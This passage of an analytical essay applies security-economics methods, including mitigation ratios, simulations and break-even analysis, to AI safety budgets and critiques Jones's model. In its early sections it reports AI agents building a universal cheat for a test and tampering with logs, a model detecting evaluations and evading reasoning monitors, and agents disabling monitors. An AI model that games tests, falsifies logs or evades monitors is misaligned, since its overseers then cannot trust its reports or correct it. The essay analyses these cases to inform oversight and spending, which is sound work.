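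Surveys of wealth face the same difficulty, so the US Survey of Consumer Finances adds a separate sample of very rich households. This is harder in cybercrime surveys because no one has a list of the worst-hit victims. Insurance claims are better evidence than unverified survey answers, although they leave out losses below the deductible and above the policy limit. A firm that uses its own invoices avoids most of these errors for the incidents it has had.

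Developers of AI agents should be in a better position because their systems can log every action, though the agents may interfere with the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Logs also record actions, not costs, so someone still has to estimate what a break-in cost its victim. Poor loss data seem about as serious a problem for AI as for ordinary security, though for different reasons.

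### Guessing what a safeguard prevented

The mitigation ratio is often the least certain number in the formula. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year and buys a safeguard that may or may not halve that chance. The firm has a 59% chance of going five years without a breach if the safeguard does nothing, and a 77% chance if it works. Five years without a breach are therefore only slight evidence that the money was well spent.

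Attackers also respond to defences, so a ratio measured last year may not hold next year. Statistics on past events can help with common attacks, since a firm can count how many malicious emails its filter stops, but they are less useful against a skilled attacker who studies the filter first. ISACA's *Quantifying information risk and security* calls deliberate attacks "unpredictable, not random" and concludes that such statistics cannot help, which overstates the problem for common attacks.

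An analyst's guesses can change the result even more when the disaster is rarer than the embarrassing incident described earlier. Schneier imagines someone in charge of preventing terrorism at a chlorine plant. An explosion might cost the company $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion, and its yearly chance might be one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. Depending on the analyst's guesses, the plant can justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year.

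The usual remedy is to test the safeguard. Security teams hire people to attack their systems, and Stogner and Voicu recommend introducing a control in stages so that the firm can compare groups with and without it. Testing is easier with AI because a developer can run the same model thousands of times both with and without a monitor. For everyday errors, the objection is therefore weaker for AI than for ordinary security.

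The objection is stronger for deliberate misbehaviour, because a model may detect that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

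An agent that behaves well when it recognises a test could distort the measured mitigation ratio. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 100 of 10,000 test runs. The developer adds a monitor that catches nothing but makes 80% of the runs recognisable as tests, and the agent behaves well in those runs. Harmful actions fall to 20, so the developer measures a mitigation ratio of 80% when the true figure is zero. If the agent recognised the tests equally often with and without the monitor, the measured ratio could still be right, but the developer would underestimate how often the agent causes harm.

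Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and so attacked real systems as if in an exercise. If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its situation, its behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. However, METR found that the most advanced models wrote out their reasoning in ordinary language when they worked on hard tasks, which makes it likely that monitors can catch misconduct. Monitors in real use had caught many harmful actions, although their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them.

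### Ranges, simulations and expert scenarios

When inputs are uncertain, many analysts use ranges instead of single figures. In the FAIR method, which Stogner and Voicu use, analysts estimate one range for how often an incident happens and another for what it costs. When data are scarce, they ask experts they have trained to judge their own uncertainty. A computer can then draw values from each range thousands of times to estimate the distribution of losses.

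Applying this to Schneier's chlorine plant represents the uncertainty more honestly without reducing it. If all nine combinations of cost and probability are equally likely, the average expected loss is about $13,700 a year, compared with $1,000 using the middle guesses. The most pessimistic combination supplies 81% of that average, so the result depends mainly on whether that combination belongs in the range.

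The exercise does show where better information would help. If engineers could rule out the $10 billion loss, the average would fall to about $2,000. Stogner and Voicu recommend focusing on inputs that could change the decision and testing extreme cases, such as several failures at once. Iannacone and Bridges found that studies of security tools rarely checked which inputs most affected the result.

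Simulation also leaves out any event that nobody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to find such events for advanced AI. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the groups repeat the process. The aim is to avoid what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to judge future risks only from past experience.

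Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium. The programme specified the street corner, the bomb's size and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. They also argue that it can reduce excessive pessimism, because writers have to explain how a disaster would unfold and what might stop it. They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should make the underwriters less likely to assign a scenario a higher probability just because it is vivid.

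The method is more convincing for costs than for probabilities. The Atlanta question was about what the bomb would cost, not how likely it was. Underwriters can estimate the cost from the buildings and workers nearby, but they have no past claims for estimating the probability of a new kind of AI catastrophe. If one underwriter put the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another put it at one in 100,000, their expected losses would be $1 billion and $10 million a year. Decades without a catastrophe would not show which estimate was closer.

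## Estimates of what a country should spend on AI safety

A government has no better source of probabilities for an AI catastrophe than those underwriters, but it has a standard way to price the deaths. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure is a price for small changes in risk, not for a particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

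In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies a value of $10 million per life to the chance that AI kills everyone. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

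The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. To set a budget, a government also has to know how much risk a given sum would remove, and Jones built a model to estimate this.

### Jones's model

The model has a single danger, which arrives at the end of a period of several years. Until then, people can give up some of their consumption to make it less likely. If each of N people spends x, the chance of extinction is

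δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · e^(−αNx)

Jones does not mention Gordon and Loeb, but this is a breach probability function with extinction as the breach. The first term is risk that no amount of money can remove. The second shrinks as spending rises, and has the same exponential form as the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families. The baseline inputs are:

- δ0, the risk with no spending, is 1%.
- φ, the share of that risk that money could ever remove, is one half.
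- α measures how effective spending is. Jones sets it so that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.
- The period lasts ten years.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth 180 years of consumption today. By the end of the decade that person has fewer years left, and after discounting the figure is about 120.

Jones considers the baseline conservative. It counts only people alive now, and the 1% is well below the median answer of 5% or 10% in a large survey of AI researchers.

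The best budget is the one that satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

The left side is the value of the last dollar of consumption that people give up, and the right side is the value of the extra safety it buys, where V is the value of future life and β discounts it. This is Gordon and Loeb's rule that the last dollar spent should prevent a dollar of loss, except that here each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. Doubling the risk therefore does not double the best budget.

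Under his baseline assumptions, Jones found that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the extinction risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

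### Checking the model with ROSI

The inputs in Jones's March 2025 draft give a negative ROSI, although Jones does not calculate one.

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and, according to the draft, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, removing 0.33 percentage points of risk is worth about 0.40 years. The model treats GDP and consumption as equal, so the ROSI is (0.40 − 1.58)/1.58, or about −75%. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.2 years, less than the programme costs.

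The problem appears to be in the condition for the best budget. Jones's x is a share of output in every year of the decade, so the right side of the condition includes the safety bought by ten years of spending. The left side includes the consumption lost in only one of those years. Counting all ten gives

10 · u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

Solving Jones's original condition with his inputs reproduces the 15.8% and his results for other cases, so this is probably not a misreading of the model. Treating the 15.8% as a single payment in one year does not justify it either, because the payment would then remove only about 0.05 percentage points of risk, worth about 6% of a year's consumption.

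When the cost of all ten years is included, the best budget at the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar prevents only about 42 cents of expected loss. Spending is worthwhile if the extinction risk is above about 2.4%.

| Case | Best budget by the draft's condition (share of GDP a year) | Best budget with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
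| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Value of a life $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |
| Extinction risk of 5% | about 33% | about 8% |

The draft does not include the 5% case, so both figures in the last row are recalculations. By a rough calculation, the correction would also mean that more than four fifths of the draws in Jones's simulation give a budget of zero, as would about half in another of Jones's simulations, where the extinction risk could be anywhere up to 10%.

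Jones wanted to show that even a 1% risk justifies very large spending by people who care only about themselves. His own inputs don't support that, but they do support very large spending if the risk is 5%, when spending 8% of GDP a year would return about 60% more than it cost. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 5%, and expert surveys are weak evidence for telling those apart.

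Jones has kept his original conclusion in later statements. In slides from August 2025, he used the same condition and reported the same results, though he closed with a smaller figure of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP. In the abstract of his published chapter, he still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article from January, put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and repeated the 8% average.

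### What asteroid defence implies about the price of a life

Judith Chevalier, an economist who wrote a published reply to Jones, questioned the $10 million value placed on a life. Regulators use that figure for hazards such as car accidents, which kill a few people at a time and which a country can reduce for its own citizens. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) used asteroids as a closer comparison to AI, because they could destroy a city or end civilisation, and stopping them can protect people outside the country that pays for it.

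The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier generously estimates the cost at $3 billion. Without this work, the chance of an asteroid strike that killed all or much of the US population would be about 2.4 in a million per year. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved this risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

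Chevalier reads this as a sign that societies may not be willing to pay what Jones's method recommends. The comparison is a good warning about politics, but weaker evidence of what a life is worth. The company in the earlier example paid $25,000 for a virus scanner that prevented $75,000 of loss, which doesn't mean it valued the loss at $25,000. Asteroid defence may simply be cheap. At $7.5 million a life, the $3 billion programme has a ROSI of about 920%, which suggests that the government should buy more, if anything left to buy works as well. Chevalier avoids this problem only by assuming that each further dollar would have achieved as much as the last, and acknowledges that the implied value of a life would be higher if further dollars achieved less.

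Public opinion doesn't suggest indifference either. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. One of Chevalier's explanations is that voters find it hard to judge how much to spend on a very unlikely risk. They would find it even harder with AI, where the probability is disputed.

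Chevalier's point about other countries seems stronger. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing, since they get the protection anyway. Countries have the same incentive to free-ride on AI safety research. Limits on AI development could have a worse effect, because a country that holds back leaves more of the market to its rivals, which may respond by taking greater risks. Jones's model treats everyone as one decision-maker who pays all the costs and gets all the benefits, so it leaves out these effects and the external losses that make a single company or country spend too little.

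Jones's assumption that the loss of everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths is also open to philosophical doubt. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned it as well, in slides for a 2025 conference (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). Someone who thinks extinction is worse than that, because it also prevents future generations from existing, would want a larger budget than Jones's selfish baseline gives. Chevalier raises the opposite possibility, that the public considers extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths.

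### Break-even analysis

A government can avoid some of these disputes by using break-even analysis, which calculates how much risk a programme must remove to repay its cost. Officials then only have to judge whether the programme is likely to remove at least that much, without estimating the actual amount.

RAND, an American research organisation, used the method to study a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

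Suppose the United States is considering a $10 billion research programme. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million people are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Dividing the cost by that sum shows that the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in a million. If the risk is 1% to begin with, the programme has to reduce it by only one part in 3,400. Even at Chevalier's $0.75 million a life, the threshold would be about 4 in 100,000, or one part in 255 of the 1% risk.

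The method is appealing because these thresholds look very easy to pass, but they look that way only because nobody has an intuition for how much safety $10 billion buys. On the baseline curve of the corrected version of Jones's model, $10 billion would lower the extinction risk by about 1.1 in a million. The threshold is 3 in a million, so the programme would return less than 40 cents on the dollar. To break even, it would have to be between two and three times as effective as Jones assumed. That isn't demanding, since Jones chose his figure for a country spending an entire year's GDP, and the first few projects are likely to be better than average.

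A programme can also break even without preventing extinction. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a separate RAND paper, argues that damaging AI accidents may become normal, as accidents are in other complicated systems. It cites earlier RAND scenarios in which a single incident costs millions to billions of dollars but falls well short of a national catastrophe. The $10 billion programme would break even by preventing ten $1 billion incidents. This argument is better for readers who doubt that AI could kill everyone, and evidence from real incidents could eventually confirm or refute it.

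Smaller countries face a much higher threshold. A country of 10 million people that counted only its own citizens would need the same programme to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is 34 times the reduction the United States would need. Such a country would do better to let the United States pay, as Chevalier feared, or to share the cost with other countries.

Break-even analysis can make a reasonable case for a modest programme in a large country. It can't show which programme to choose, because the threshold depends only on the cost and the value of what is at stake. A $10 billion programme that would lower the risk by 4 in a million passes the same test as one that would lower it by 400 in a million.

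Break-even analysis can't set the size of the budget either. Suppose the first $10 billion lowers the risk by 10 in a million and a second $10 billion achieves nothing. The threshold for the combined $20 billion is about 6 in a million, so the larger programme passes, although half of the money is wasted. A manager who approves any budget with a positive ROSI makes the same mistake. Avoiding it requires an estimate of how much the second $10 billion would reduce the risk, and break-even analysis was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

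A low threshold also does not rule out harm. A programme might have a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by 20 in a million. Someone who asked only whether it could plausibly achieve a reduction of 3 in a million would approve it, but on average it would raise the risk by 2 in a million. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of $6.8 billion on top of the programme's $10 billion cost.

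This possibility worries some people who want more safety work. In a discussion of Jones's paper under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. They observed that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it, and they were very concerned about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. This disagreement doesn't show that the money would do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that a programme has a mitigation ratio above zero just because it has "safety" in its name.

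### How much safety a dollar buys

Jones had no data on what safety spending achieves. His assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess, so he varied it from 0% to 99% in the simulations. The best budget depends just as much on the shape of the curve. Before introducing his exponential curve, Jones made a rougher calculation in which a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. For a 1% risk, with the cost of all ten years included and a life worth 120 years of consumption, that version gives a best budget of about 0.12% of GDP, or some $37 billion a year, while the exponential curve gives zero. The rougher version gives a higher budget because it assumes the first dollars are extremely effective. That may be too optimistic, but no experiment has ruled out either curve.

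Lashkari noted that it is unclear what an investment in AI safety would consist of, whereas the costs of the Covid response were well defined. Jones's minimum would have matched all investment in AI at the time, which was about 1% of US GDP. The United States was spending between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on climate change, where the dangers are more predictable. Lashkari added that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the development of AI. If a safety measure delays a useful medical system by a year, an estimate of the measure's value should count the harm from the delay, even though it isn't in any budget.

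Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer that divides a fixed stock of computing power among capability research, safety research, and its customers. Extra safety research has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the dangerous period and delays the better services that customers would get at the end of it. In the model, the developer should take computing power only from customers if the improvement in those later services is above a certain threshold, and from capability research as well if it is below.

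The modelled benefits are far larger than Jones's. Shifting computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it is 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it is 25%. At Jones's valuation, a reduction of 11 percentage points would be worth about 13 years of consumption if the catastrophe killed everyone, which would justify almost any budget.

Gan's percentages come from a calibrated simulation, not from observed safety research, so they can't establish how much safety a dollar buys. They also aren't two independent findings, because both cases assume that safety research is about as productive, and in both the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) falls by just under half. The cases differ in their starting risk. Gan's model is more useful for deciding where the computing power should come from. Under the rules Gan tested, a developer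 loses little by committing a fixed share to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also makes its systems more capable.
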